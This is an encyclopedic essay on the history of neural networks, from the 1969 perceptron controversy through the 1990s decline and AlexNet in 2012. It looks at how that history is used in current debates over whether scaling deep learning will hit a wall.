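# The Neural Network Revival as an Analogy in Debates over the Limits of Deep Learning

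## How neural networks fell out of favour and came back

The neural network revival is the return of neural networks to the centre of artificial intelligence research after more than a decade out of favour. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections (weights) from examples. By the late 1990s, most researchers in machine learning and computer vision thought the technique was outdated. In 2012, a large neural network from the University of Toronto won the field's best-known image recognition contest by an unexpectedly large margin. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported the result in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Within a few years, deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, was the standard approach. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots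 are also neural networks.

Both sides of the debate over deep learning's future now cite this history. Proponents of scaling, which means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters, expect it to keep producing major advances. They use the revival to discount wall claims, which hold that deep learning will soon stop giving important gains, arguing that experts were wrong to write off neural networks once before. Skeptics, who think current methods will fall short of general intelligence, argue that today's methods could lose their place as quickly as those that dominated the field in 2011. Both arguments depend heavily on what researchers rejected, how firmly they rejected it, and what changed their minds.

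### Networks, backpropagation and support vector machines

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the outputs of the units in the layer below by the weights on its connections to them, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Unit $j$ computes $y_j = f(\sum_i w_{ij}\,y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $f$ can be as simple as a function that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. In a network for reading handwritten digits, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer gives ten scores, one per digit. Nobody writes a rule for what a 7 looks like. The weights determine what the network can do, and they start out as random numbers.

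To train a network, a program shows it a labelled example, measures the error in its scores, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. The right change is hard to work out for a weight in the middle of the network, because changing it affects everything above it. Backpropagation therefore starts at the output and works down. The program first computes how the error $E$ changes with the total input $z_k$ of each top unit $k$. The error then changes with the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ at the rate $y_j \cdot \partial E/\partial z_k$, where $y_j$ is the output of unit $j$. The program passes the values of $\partial E/\partial z_k$ back through the weights to make the same calculation for the next layer down. One backward sweep yields a correction for every weight in the network. In their review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the procedure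 as nothing more than a practical application of the chain rule of calculus.

Training a neural network in small steps that reduce its error can in principle end in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist. The support vector machine, which many researchers came to prefer, avoids this problem. It treats examples as points in a space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. That problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find, and there is a body of theory on how well the result should do with new cases. For curved boundaries, the user picks a kernel, a formula for how similar two examples are. However, a support vector machine does not learn what to look for in a picture. LeCun and colleagues point out that generic kernels generalise poorly to cases far from the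 training examples, so engineers had to design good features by hand. A researcher choosing between the two methods around 1998 had to give up either learned features or the support vector machine's guarantees.

### The earlier collapse, around 1969

Neural networks fell from favour once before their decline in the 1990s, and the two declines are easy to confuse. The first concerned the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In *Between the Booms*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes the hardware as a 400-pixel camera feeding a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not compute. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes only if exactly one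 of two inputs is on. A single layer of weights can only separate the yes cases from the no cases with a straight line, and no straight line does this for "exclusive or".

A second layer of weights removes the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered only the single-layer machine, and for multilayer networks they offered a pessimistic view that they called an intuitive judgement. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, shows how the field nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in a 1970 review that the book's perceptron was not what an enthusiast would call typical, but this made no difference. Two of the main groups had abandoned neural networks before the book came out, and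 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was backing symbolic AI, which works by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that symbolic AI's rise to authority led the field to read the proofs as showing that neural networks were a dead end. Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

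### The boom after 1986 and the second decline

Neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature*. Others had found the method earlier, but this version caught on. Olazaran collected figures on the growth that followed. By one count, the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A conference in San Diego drew 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 a year later. DARPA put $33 million into a 28-month programme, whose sponsor reportedly called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". By the end of 1990 there were about 300 vendors. Writing in 1991, Olazaran thought it was clear that this time the controversy between neural networks and symbolic AI would not end with the rejection of either side. Before the end of the 1990s, machine learning researchers had largely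 dropped neural networks, but in favour of support vector machines and other statistical methods rather than symbolic AI.

The boom did leave a working product. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and others built convolutional networks, which slide a small detector with one set of weights across the whole image. This means they need far fewer weights and can spot a stroke wherever it appears. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, described the approach in 1998. A manufacturer had put the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, and by the late 1990s the system was reading over 10% of cheques in the United States.

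Early neural networks failed on larger and messier pictures, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* in Understanding AI. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most impressive, proved very hard to train. LeCun and colleagues recall that many people came to believe that learning useful features from raw data with little built-in knowledge was infeasible, and that training would get stuck in poor local minima. The decline is hard to date. Haigh, a student in Manchester in the mid-1990s, remembers neural networks as new and exciting, and the standard textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters, but LeCun and colleagues place the abandonment of neural networks in the late 1990s. Interest was probably falling among researchers while it was still growing in university teaching.

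This second decline differed from the first in almost every way relevant to the analogy. The critics of 1969 had correct theorems, though people read too much into them. In the 1990s nobody had proved anything against multilayer networks, which were in commercial use. Critics instead made the practical judgement that the networks were hard to train and offered too little in return. The preferred alternative had also changed, from hand-written rules to a rival way of learning from data. The claim that experts once "proved" neural networks could not work, and were refuted in 2012, wrongly combines the two episodes. Backpropagation answered the worry about multilayer networks a quarter of a century before AlexNet.

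### How real the dismissal was

Most accounts of the dismissal come from supporters of neural networks looking back after the methods had succeeded. The best evidence from the time is *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 conference paper by three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. They wrote that neural networks had "fallen out of favor in research in the last 5 years". They also reported that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) had pointed out that "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" correlated positively. The paper gives no figures, and the correlation could partly reflect weaker submissions on an ageing topic. But the remark came from the organisers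 of a conference named after neural computation, and people remembered it.

Jitendra Malik, who counted himself among the skeptics, also remembered the title effect, as an inside joke, in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017. He wrote that the mainstream of computer vision did not believe neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. In a prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe a paper by LeCun and collaborators that the leading vision conference rejected because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is one side's account of a referee's decision, but it fits what Malik says about his own views.

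Neural networks still produced competitive results while they were being dismissed. Simard and colleagues tested theirs on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and enlarged the training set with slightly distorted copies of the images. With simple distortions, their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.6%, matching the best support vector machine in their comparison. With elastic distortions, which imitate the wobble of a hand, the error rate fell to 0.4%, the best result they knew of. They attributed the slowdown in research to a belief that training a network took "arcane black magic".

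Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Lugano had worked on neural networks throughout, has objected to the story more sharply. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he calls it misleading to write, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did, that the mainstream had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* lists contest wins and records in 1994, 2003 and 2009. In 2011 his group won a contest on German traffic signs with 99.46% correct, while the 32 human participants averaged 98.84% and the best of them scored 99.22% (KDnuggets, *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions*, 2012). In February 2012, months before AlexNet, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber stated in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their networks could match people on digits and traffic signs and that traditional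 methods could not.

Both accounts can be true. Vision researchers regarded MNIST as a "toy" dataset, and Malik recalls telling Hinton that only results on the real-world image collections used in the field would convince them. So they knew that neural networks did well on small, tidy problems, but doubted that this would carry over to the problems they cared about.

### The groups that carried on

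A few groups kept working: Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's at New York University, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Around 2006, researchers brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a new way to train deep networks. They first trained each layer, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, then stacked the layers and adjusted the whole network with ordinary backpropagation. In 2009 this approach broke a record in speech recognition, with the help of graphics processors (GPUs) that trained networks 10 or 20 times faster, and by 2012 descendants of that system were running on Android phones. Vision researchers were less impressed. Malik recalls that these unsupervised techniques had little success on the benchmarks his field followed, and LeCun and colleagues concede that the layer-by-layer stage later proved necessary only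 for small datasets.

The other ingredient was a large labelled dataset, built by Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks. After joining Princeton in 2007, she set out to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly meet. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Understanding AI recounts that her team first estimated the labelling would take more than 18 years, then cut that to two by hiring workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The dataset, ImageNet, held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The main computer vision conference gave it a poster slot in 2009. Li then turned part of it into an annual contest with 1,000 categories. Entries based on support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner was barely better than the first. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for the algorithms of the day.

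### AlexNet and the turn

The 2012 contest gave each program about 1.2 million labelled training images and then tested it on new ones. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed features.

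The headline figure slightly overstates the network's performance because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single network trained only on the contest data had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. The best error in the 2010 contest was 28.2%. Other researchers later lowered the error on that year's test to 25.7%, and AlexNet lowered it to 17.0%.

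AlexNet was similar in design to LeCun's digit readers. It had eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional, while LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers. It differed mainly in size, with 60 million parameters against 60,000. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. Krizhevsky and colleagues also added several technical improvements, including a simpler unit function that sped up learning and a method called dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. They made an early and plain case for scaling, writing that all their experiments suggested that simply waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve the results.

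Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. LeCun, in the audience, stood up and called it an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision. Malik, who was also there, remembers a more divided audience. Everyone was impressed, but people asked whether the success would extend from labelling whole images to finding objects within them, whether other groups could reproduce it, and what guaranteed that training would find good minima. Believers and skeptics went back to their laboratories to check. Ross Girshick and colleagues soon adapted the network to object detection and got the best results on a benchmark the field already trusted, and "within a year or two", in Malik's words, the evidence was clear. The experiments persuaded the skeptics, although nobody had a theoretical answer to the question about minima.

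Within months, Google paid $44 million for the firm that Hinton and his two students had set up. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues described convolutional networks as the dominant approach to almost all recognition and detection tasks, and named Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Yahoo!, Twitter and Adobe among the companies building on them.

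## What the critics of neural networks got wrong and what they got right

The claim that experts dismissed neural networks and that 2012 proved them wrong leaves open what the experts believed. A researcher with a low opinion of neural networks in 2000 might have held any of three views:

- *The impossibility claim*: neural networks can never learn hard tasks, such as recognising everyday objects in photographs.
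- *The resource claim*: neural networks will not learn hard tasks with the data and computers available.
- *The career claim*: a researcher does better to work on something else for now.

A single success disproves the impossibility claim. The resource claim applies to a particular time, so a success in 2012 is not evidence that it was false in 1995. The career claim is advice about how to spend the next few years, and it can be good advice even if the method succeeds two decades later. The revival counts against the experts only to the extent that they held the impossibility claim or kept repeating the resource claim after it had stopped being true.

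### "Never going to work"

*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, the transcript of Hinton's Turing Award talk, contains the bluntest version of the claim that training deep networks was impossible. Hinton recalls that most of the machine learning community thought training a deep network from random weights was crazy and "never going to work" unless somebody built in a good deal of knowledge by hand. He also remembers a reviewer, around 2009, writing of a paper by Bengio that neural networks had no place in a machine learning conference. Hinton is paraphrasing opponents he mostly does not name, after his side won, so his account is better evidence of the mood than of the arguments.

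Hinton describes an earlier period in Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview on the history of AI at Edinburgh. When he arrived there as a graduate student in 1972, almost everyone told him that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be nonsense. Others said that networks could never be intelligent because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through and later picks up where it left off. Hinton built a network that could. It drew a capital I by first drawing a T, then recovering from a short-term memory what it had been doing, and adding the bottom stroke. He presented it in 1973, but nobody changed their mind. His audience wondered why anyone would bother when an ordinary program could already do recursion.

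Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made a far more careful case. They treated a network as a statistical estimator. Given a training set $D$, it produces a function $f(x;D)$ that guesses the answer $y$ for an input $x$. The best possible guess is the average answer for that input, $E[y\mid x]$. Averaged over all the training sets of a given size that one might have drawn, the squared distance from the best guess splits into two parts:

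$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E[y\mid x])^2\big]=\big(E_D[f(x;D)]-E[y\mid x]\big)^2+E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

The first part of the error is the square of the bias, which measures how far off the guesses are on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the guess depends on which examples are in the training set. A rigid model, such as one that can only draw straight boundaries, has low variance but a large bias if the true boundary bends. A flexible network can fit almost any boundary, so its bias is small but its variance is large. Without restrictions on the network, only more examples will reduce the variance.

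Geman and his co-authors accepted that, with enough examples, a network could in principle learn to read every legible handwritten character from raw pixels. Theorems guarantee that flexible methods approach the best possible performance as the training set grows towards infinity. But they objected that a large enough training set "exists only in theory". They concluded that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples was theoretically achievable but not feasible in practice, because too many would be needed.

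They argued this resource claim well, but they made stronger claims in the same paper. In the abstract, they call the networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems" in machine perception, whatever the hardware. In the introduction, they promise to show that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible" without carefully designed built-in assumptions. They also wrote that the training set for the character-reading problem would *always* be much too small. Their argument was about how many examples a network needs, but "always" also depends on how many examples people would one day collect, and they had no argument about that.

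A network learned to recognise objects in real scenes once ImageNet supplied enough examples. AlexNet's rivals in 2012 could train on the same photographs, but they lost by a wide margin. That result also counts against a more technical claim by Geman and colleagues, who saw no reason to expect a network's learned features to do much better than other flexible methods, such as the kernels that support vector machines use. On their view, more data should have helped every method about equally.

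The positive advice from Geman and colleagues has aged better. They wanted researchers to build the right assumptions into the machine, and they cited LeCun's early digit reader as one network that had benefited from a constrained design. A convolutional network's shared detectors are one such assumption, and Hinton says they make it much more data-efficient. AlexNet relied on them. But Geman and colleagues overestimated how much had to be built in. In one experiment, they classified small black-and-white images of digits by comparing each with its nearest neighbours. The method did about as well as a backpropagation network when it compared images pixel by pixel, and significantly better when it measured how far one shape had to bend to match another. They took this as a sign that representation mattered more than learning. Eleven years later, Simard's group at Microsoft put much the same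 knowledge about wobbly handwriting into the training examples instead, and the network learned it from them.

### Hinton's diagnosis

In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning Lecture 13a*, part of his 2012 online course, Hinton explained why researchers had abandoned backpropagation in the 1990s. The popular explanation was that it could not make good use of many layers, except in convolutional networks. Support vector machines worked better, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much fancier theory. Hinton said this explanation was largely wrong. He said the real reasons were that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that the deep networks of the time were too small and that researchers had not set the networks' starting weights sensibly.

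The starting weights matter because backpropagation sends the error signal down from the output, and each layer multiplies it by the weights and by the slope of the unit's function. The S-shaped function that was then standard has a slope of at most one quarter. If the weights also start out small, the signal shrinks at every layer. If each layer cuts it to a quarter, about one part in 65,000 is left after eight layers, so the bottom layers, which should be learning to detect features in the image, hardly change.

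Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo give a later, four-item version of Hinton's list, in which labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. These factors are ten times larger for data and a thousand times larger for computing than in the earlier list, so they cannot be taken as measurements. The other two items are that researchers had chosen their starting weights "in a stupid way" and had used the wrong non-linear function, an S-shaped one, for their units. The simpler unit in AlexNet has a slope of one whenever its total input is positive, so an active unit passes the signal down without shrinking it.

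If the diagnosis by Hinton, the best-known champion of neural networks, is right, critics were wrong to say that the networks could not succeed, but right that they would not master vision on the machines of 1995. In the Turing lecture, Hinton also concedes that he and his colleagues had been convinced in the 1980s that backpropagation would solve everything, and that it was "basically a disappointment".

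A researcher in 1995 could have tried to fix the two design mistakes on an ordinary workstation, by using better starting weights and a simpler unit. These changes would not have produced AlexNet without the data, but they might have made deep networks look much less hopeless. So some of what critics saw as a weakness of the method was a lack of know-how among the people using it.

Hinton is harshest about the fear of local minima. He told Galanos that people believed for many years, without checking, that training got stuck in them. They could have taken a network that had stopped improving and measured the curvature of the error in every direction to see whether it was at a true minimum, on a plateau or at a saddle point. His criticism is a little unfair, because researchers in the mid-1990s did test whether training ended near the best available solution, and found that it often fell well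 short. Their result showed that something was going wrong but did not identify the cause.

It is also unfair because Hinton had once listed the problem himself. *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, an undated slide of his from the University of Toronto, lists three faults: the method needs labelled data, it is very slow in networks with several hidden layers, and "it can get stuck in poor local optima". A similar Toronto slide adds an argument from biology. The brain has about $10^{14}$ connections to set in about $10^9$ seconds, or 100,000 for every second of life, and labels could not carry that much information unless the connections were highly redundant. Reasoning like this favoured the unsupervised, layer-by-layer training of 2006, but AlexNet later learned from labels alone.

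### The bet between Vapnik and Jackel

The same lecture ended with what Hinton called a historical document, a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Support vector machines, which displaced neural networks, and some of the best neural networks of the decade came out of the same lab. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) recalls working in Jackel's group alongside Vapnik, LeCun, Bottou and Bengio, and describes the atmosphere as stimulating and competitive.

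Hinton reported two wagers between Jackel and Vapnik. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with stated conditions and bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind, and Jackel bet against him.

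Each man lost the wager he had proposed. Nobody had a theory of why big networks worked by 2000, and most of it is still missing. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay from April 2026, explains that the classical measures of how much a model can memorise, taken at face value, imply that a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless on examples outside its training set, yet AlexNet worked with 60 million. According to the same essay, the theory of 2026 has regularities such as scaling laws, but only a very rudimentary account of how training produces a capable system. Jackel was right that big networks worked, but much too hopeful about how soon anyone would know why.

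Vapnik's forecast that nobody would still be using neural networks by 2005 had failed by that date, seven years before AlexNet, because several groups were still working on them. He would easily have won a bet that most machine learning researchers would have moved to other methods by then. He was right about the field's direction over those ten years, and conference programmes alone would have made him look like the better forecaster in 2005, but he was wrong about where the field would end up.

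Hinton commented that the limit turned out to be practical. Computers and datasets had been too small, and he did not blame the missing theory or think the networks were basically hopeless. The two experts worked in the same laboratory and knew the subject as well as anyone, but they disagreed about theory, and neither wager mentions what Hinton came to think was the deciding factor.

Vapnik did not change his mind after losing. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a talk in which he granted that deep learning performed well but objected to it as ad hoc, a kind of brute force. His complaint had always been partly about what counts as a good method, which a contest result cannot settle. LeCun took the opposite view of the missing theory when the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. He answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time"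 award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, the working artefact has almost always come before the theory that explains it. If so, a field that waits for conditions and bounds before it trusts a method will tend to drop good methods early. Unlike Hinton's explanation, this one blames the critics' standards more than their hardware.

In 1995, the year of the bet, the statistician Leo Breiman complained that backpropagation networks were the panacea of the day. His complaint undercuts the story that neural network researchers were a persecuted minority. A critic could still see neural networks as the fashion and himself as the one resisting it, and the claims of the late 1980s had given him good reason to resist it. Other statisticians were pointing out that ten years of intense activity had produced rather few industrial applications, and that many of those advertised were only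 demonstrations.

Breiman, a sceptical statistician, was also right to ask why networks with so many parameters did not simply memorise their training data. He raised the question seventeen years before most of the field took notice of neural networks. A later commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, treats it as the central problem of deep learning theory.

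### The insiders' doubts

Some of the people who later shared the credit supported the career claim. LeCun stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, and spent part of that time on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. He still believed in the method. He describes those years as a black period when people mocked neural networks and data was expensive because nobody could yet gather it in bulk from the internet. Even a researcher in 1996 who fully agreed with Hinton's later diagnosis could reasonably have worked on something else until computers improved.

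Andrew Ng describes a narrower disagreement in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024). He writes that around 2008, Yoshua Bengio advised him to concentrate on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. This advice came from within the field, as Bengio was one of the few researchers who had kept neural networks going.

Ng went ahead because of small experiments at Stanford, where his students Adam Coates and Honglak Lee had plotted accuracy against the number of features for a range of models and found that every model improved as it grew. Ng presented the chart in 2010 and calls it the biggest single reason he went on to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, with scaling as its first goal. The story flatters Ng and rests on his own memory of a private conversation sixteen years earlier, but it fits the other evidence. In 2008 a researcher could believe in neural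 networks without believing in scale, and the layer-by-layer training then in favour was the sort of algorithmic invention Bengio was recommending.

The 2012 ImageNet result did not refute the career claim for most individuals. Someone who took up support vector machines in 1998 got a decade of reliable results and, as Hinton says of the vision researchers, could switch within a year once the evidence came in. Those who stayed with neural networks had papers rejected. But the claim is good advice only if some people ignore it, because if everyone had followed it, no tested network would have been ready to run on ImageNet in 2012. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, seems to have understood this. Hinton told Galanos that Newell did not believe in neural networks at all, yet thought Carnegie Mellon should have one person working on them in case the crazy stuff turned out to work.

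### Was the conventional wisdom right for its time?

A reader of Understanding AI, commenting on its history of the deep learning boom, concluded that the conventional wisdom was right, a point most tellings leave out. The reader draws on the economist Brian Arthur's idea that new technologies are combinations of older ones, and argues that the components of AlexNet did not work until someone combined them. On this view, a researcher who saw little value in neural networks in 2000, or in a giant labelled dataset in 2009, judged them accurately.

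The critics had a point, because the advance in image recognition seems to have depended on ImageNet as well as deep networks. Deep networks could already read digits very well without ImageNet, but the winning error in the ImageNet contest barely moved in the two years before they were used there. Hinton makes a similar allowance for James Lighthill, a critic in a different dispute, whose 1973 report did great damage to AI research in Britain by arguing that symbolic methods could not cope as problems grew. Hinton thinks Lighthill was completely right on the assumption that computers would not become a million times faster, and that this assumption was reasonable in 1973.

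But "did not work" is too strong for the components. Neural networks had already succeeded at reading cheques and recognising speech and traffic signs without ImageNet. By 2011 the claim about resources was becoming outdated for one task after another, and vision researchers who waited for a result on their own benchmarks were late by perhaps two or three years. That is a modest error, much smaller than the one in the popular story, in which a whole field is blind for two decades.

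The critics' evidence was that networks of a certain size, trained on a certain number of examples, gave disappointing results. This supported the conclusion that neural networks did not work well yet, but the critics too often concluded that they never would, or used words like "always" and "essentially impossible" that a busy reader would take to mean never. Geman and colleagues are the clearest example because they were so careful. Their summary gives the correct, limited conclusion, but their abstract, which more people read, gives the sweeping one.

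The difference had practical consequences. People who believe that a method lacks data have a reason to collect more, and to try again each time computers improve, while those who believe it cannot work have no reason to keep checking. The improvement in computers was roughly predictable. If they were between 1,000 and 4,000 times too slow in 1995, and speed doubled every 18 months, they would be fast enough between 2010 and 2013. (This calculation is too neat, since Hinton chose his figure in 2012, when he knew the answer.) When Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, people doubted that the algorithms of the day would gain anything from so many pictures. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data", she said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. If the field had believed that learning from examples was held back by a lack of examples, her project should have been among the most obvious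 things to fund.

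## The case for discounting claims of a wall

Supporters of scaling draw a lesson from the dismissal of neural networks. Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Most experts once said confidently that neural networks would never work.
2. Those experts were wrong.
3. The people who now claim that deep learning is about to hit a wall resemble them, both in who they are and in how they reason.
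4. Their claims therefore deserve little weight.

Few advocates state every step of the argument. At the press conference on his Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hinton gave the history and left the conclusion to his listeners. In remarks collected in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he recalled that most people in AI had said neural networks "would never work" and could not learn anything as complicated as understanding natural language, "and they were wrong". He advised people to keep a belief until they understand why it is wrong, which a skeptic who believes in some rival to deep learning could also do.

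The independent writer Gwern Branwen gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. In 2010, he wrote, the sincere believers in deep learning worldwide would have fitted into one conference room, and the rest of the field regarded these "diehard connectionists" (an older name for neural network researchers) as fanatics. Their forecasts nevertheless came true. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would speed up once a workstation costing about $1,000 was powerful enough, and he expected machines somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. Meanwhile, "eminent, respectable, serious people" went on predicting failure in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Gwern knew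 of few who had since admitted the mistake. He had shared some of their doubts. The case for scaling struck him as numerology when he first followed AI in the 2000s, and shortly before GPT-3 he thought the gains had begun to tail off.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its slogan in a 165-page essay of June 2024, writing that "you should never bet against deep learning". He wrote that year after year skeptics had claimed deep learning would not be able to do certain things, and had quickly been proved wrong. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* notes that he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, so he had a financial stake in the outcome. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a similar interest. In *The Adolescence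 of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that every few months the public either decides that AI is "hitting a wall" or gets excited about some breakthrough, while the systems' abilities have kept up a "smooth, unyielding increase". He added that it was "not certain" the trend would continue.

These advocates rely on different periods. Hinton was talking about the decades before 2012. Aschenbrenner and Amodei appeal to the record of the past ten years or so, and Gwern moves from one to the other within a page.

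### How well the premises hold

The history in the first two premises is only partly right. Some of Hinton's opponents did say "never", but the most careful critics mainly made a claim about resources, which was sound for the early 1990s. A proponent can therefore fairly cite the dismissal against someone who says that deep learning can never reach some ability, but the dismissal has much less force against someone who predicts smaller gains next year than last year.

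The weaker half of Premise 3 is its claim about who the critics are. Most of those who dismissed neural networks worked on something else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known author of wall claims, fits that pattern, since he has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. But his *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025) also lists critics of LLMs who helped build the present field, including LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the classic argument for methods that keep improving with more computation. Marcus has an interest in counting them as converts, and he concedes that he and Sutton disagree about the remedy. Still, nobody can dismiss LeCun as someone who never understood neural networks.

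The critics' reasoning looks like that of the 1990s, when critics saw small networks do badly and inferred that large ones would too. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, emphasized GPT-3's blunders. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued: "drink it. You are now dead." Gwern had already complained about critics who assume a system's flaws are permanent.

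Marcus also had an argument that did not depend on any particular blunder. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as the computation used in training grows. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so the curve could go on falling without the models coming to understand anything. The version that Gwern uses is

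$$L(C)=2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is the computation in petaflop/s-days, one of which is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more, the loss would be about 1.24. Ten times the computation always cuts the loss by about 10%, so returns to scale, measured this way, had been diminishing from the start. The dispute is over how much a small cut in the loss is worth.

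Gwern thinks a small improvement in prediction can matter a great deal. Suppose a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet a model that always got such pronouns right would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Spelling and common phrases make up most of the loss, and a model learns them early. The rest is hard to predict without keeping track of who is alive, what a freezer does or how an argument will end. On this view, a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand most of what they understand. Gwern admits that he was once skeptical, because reaching that level might have taken more text than exists or impossibly large models. He changed his mind when GPT-3 began to pick up new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had trained it to do.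 Critics of neural networks in 1995 did not have a comparable curve of improvement to account for.

Even if today's critics resembled the old ones in every way, discounting their claims would require a fair count of mistakes on both sides. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus opened his essay with this forecast and noted that six years later AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Anyone who discounted Hinton's critics then because of what had happened in 2012 would have been misled.

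Gwern's essay also contains a better filter than resemblance, which is to ask critics whether they predicted anything like GPT-3 in writing, and what specific task or number would change their minds. Proponents can take the same test, and Gwern did so in May 2022, when he published a list of forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He later graded some of them. He considers his most important error to be the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed to follow. He also expected that scale would naturally lead models to keep learning after their release, and he concedes that this had not reached practical use by 2025. But he did suggest mathematics as a field where a sudden jump might come.

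### The dismissal and the record since 2012

The dismissal of neural networks was a single episode, though proponents often present it and later claims of a wall as one long run of expert error. The episode shows that a field's consensus about neural networks can be badly wrong, and that faults which look basic can disappear with more data and computation. But the experts who dismissed neural networks were judging ones with perhaps 60,000 parameters, which had yet to succeed on the problems those experts cared about. Their error is little evidence of how much a model a million times larger would gain from growing further.

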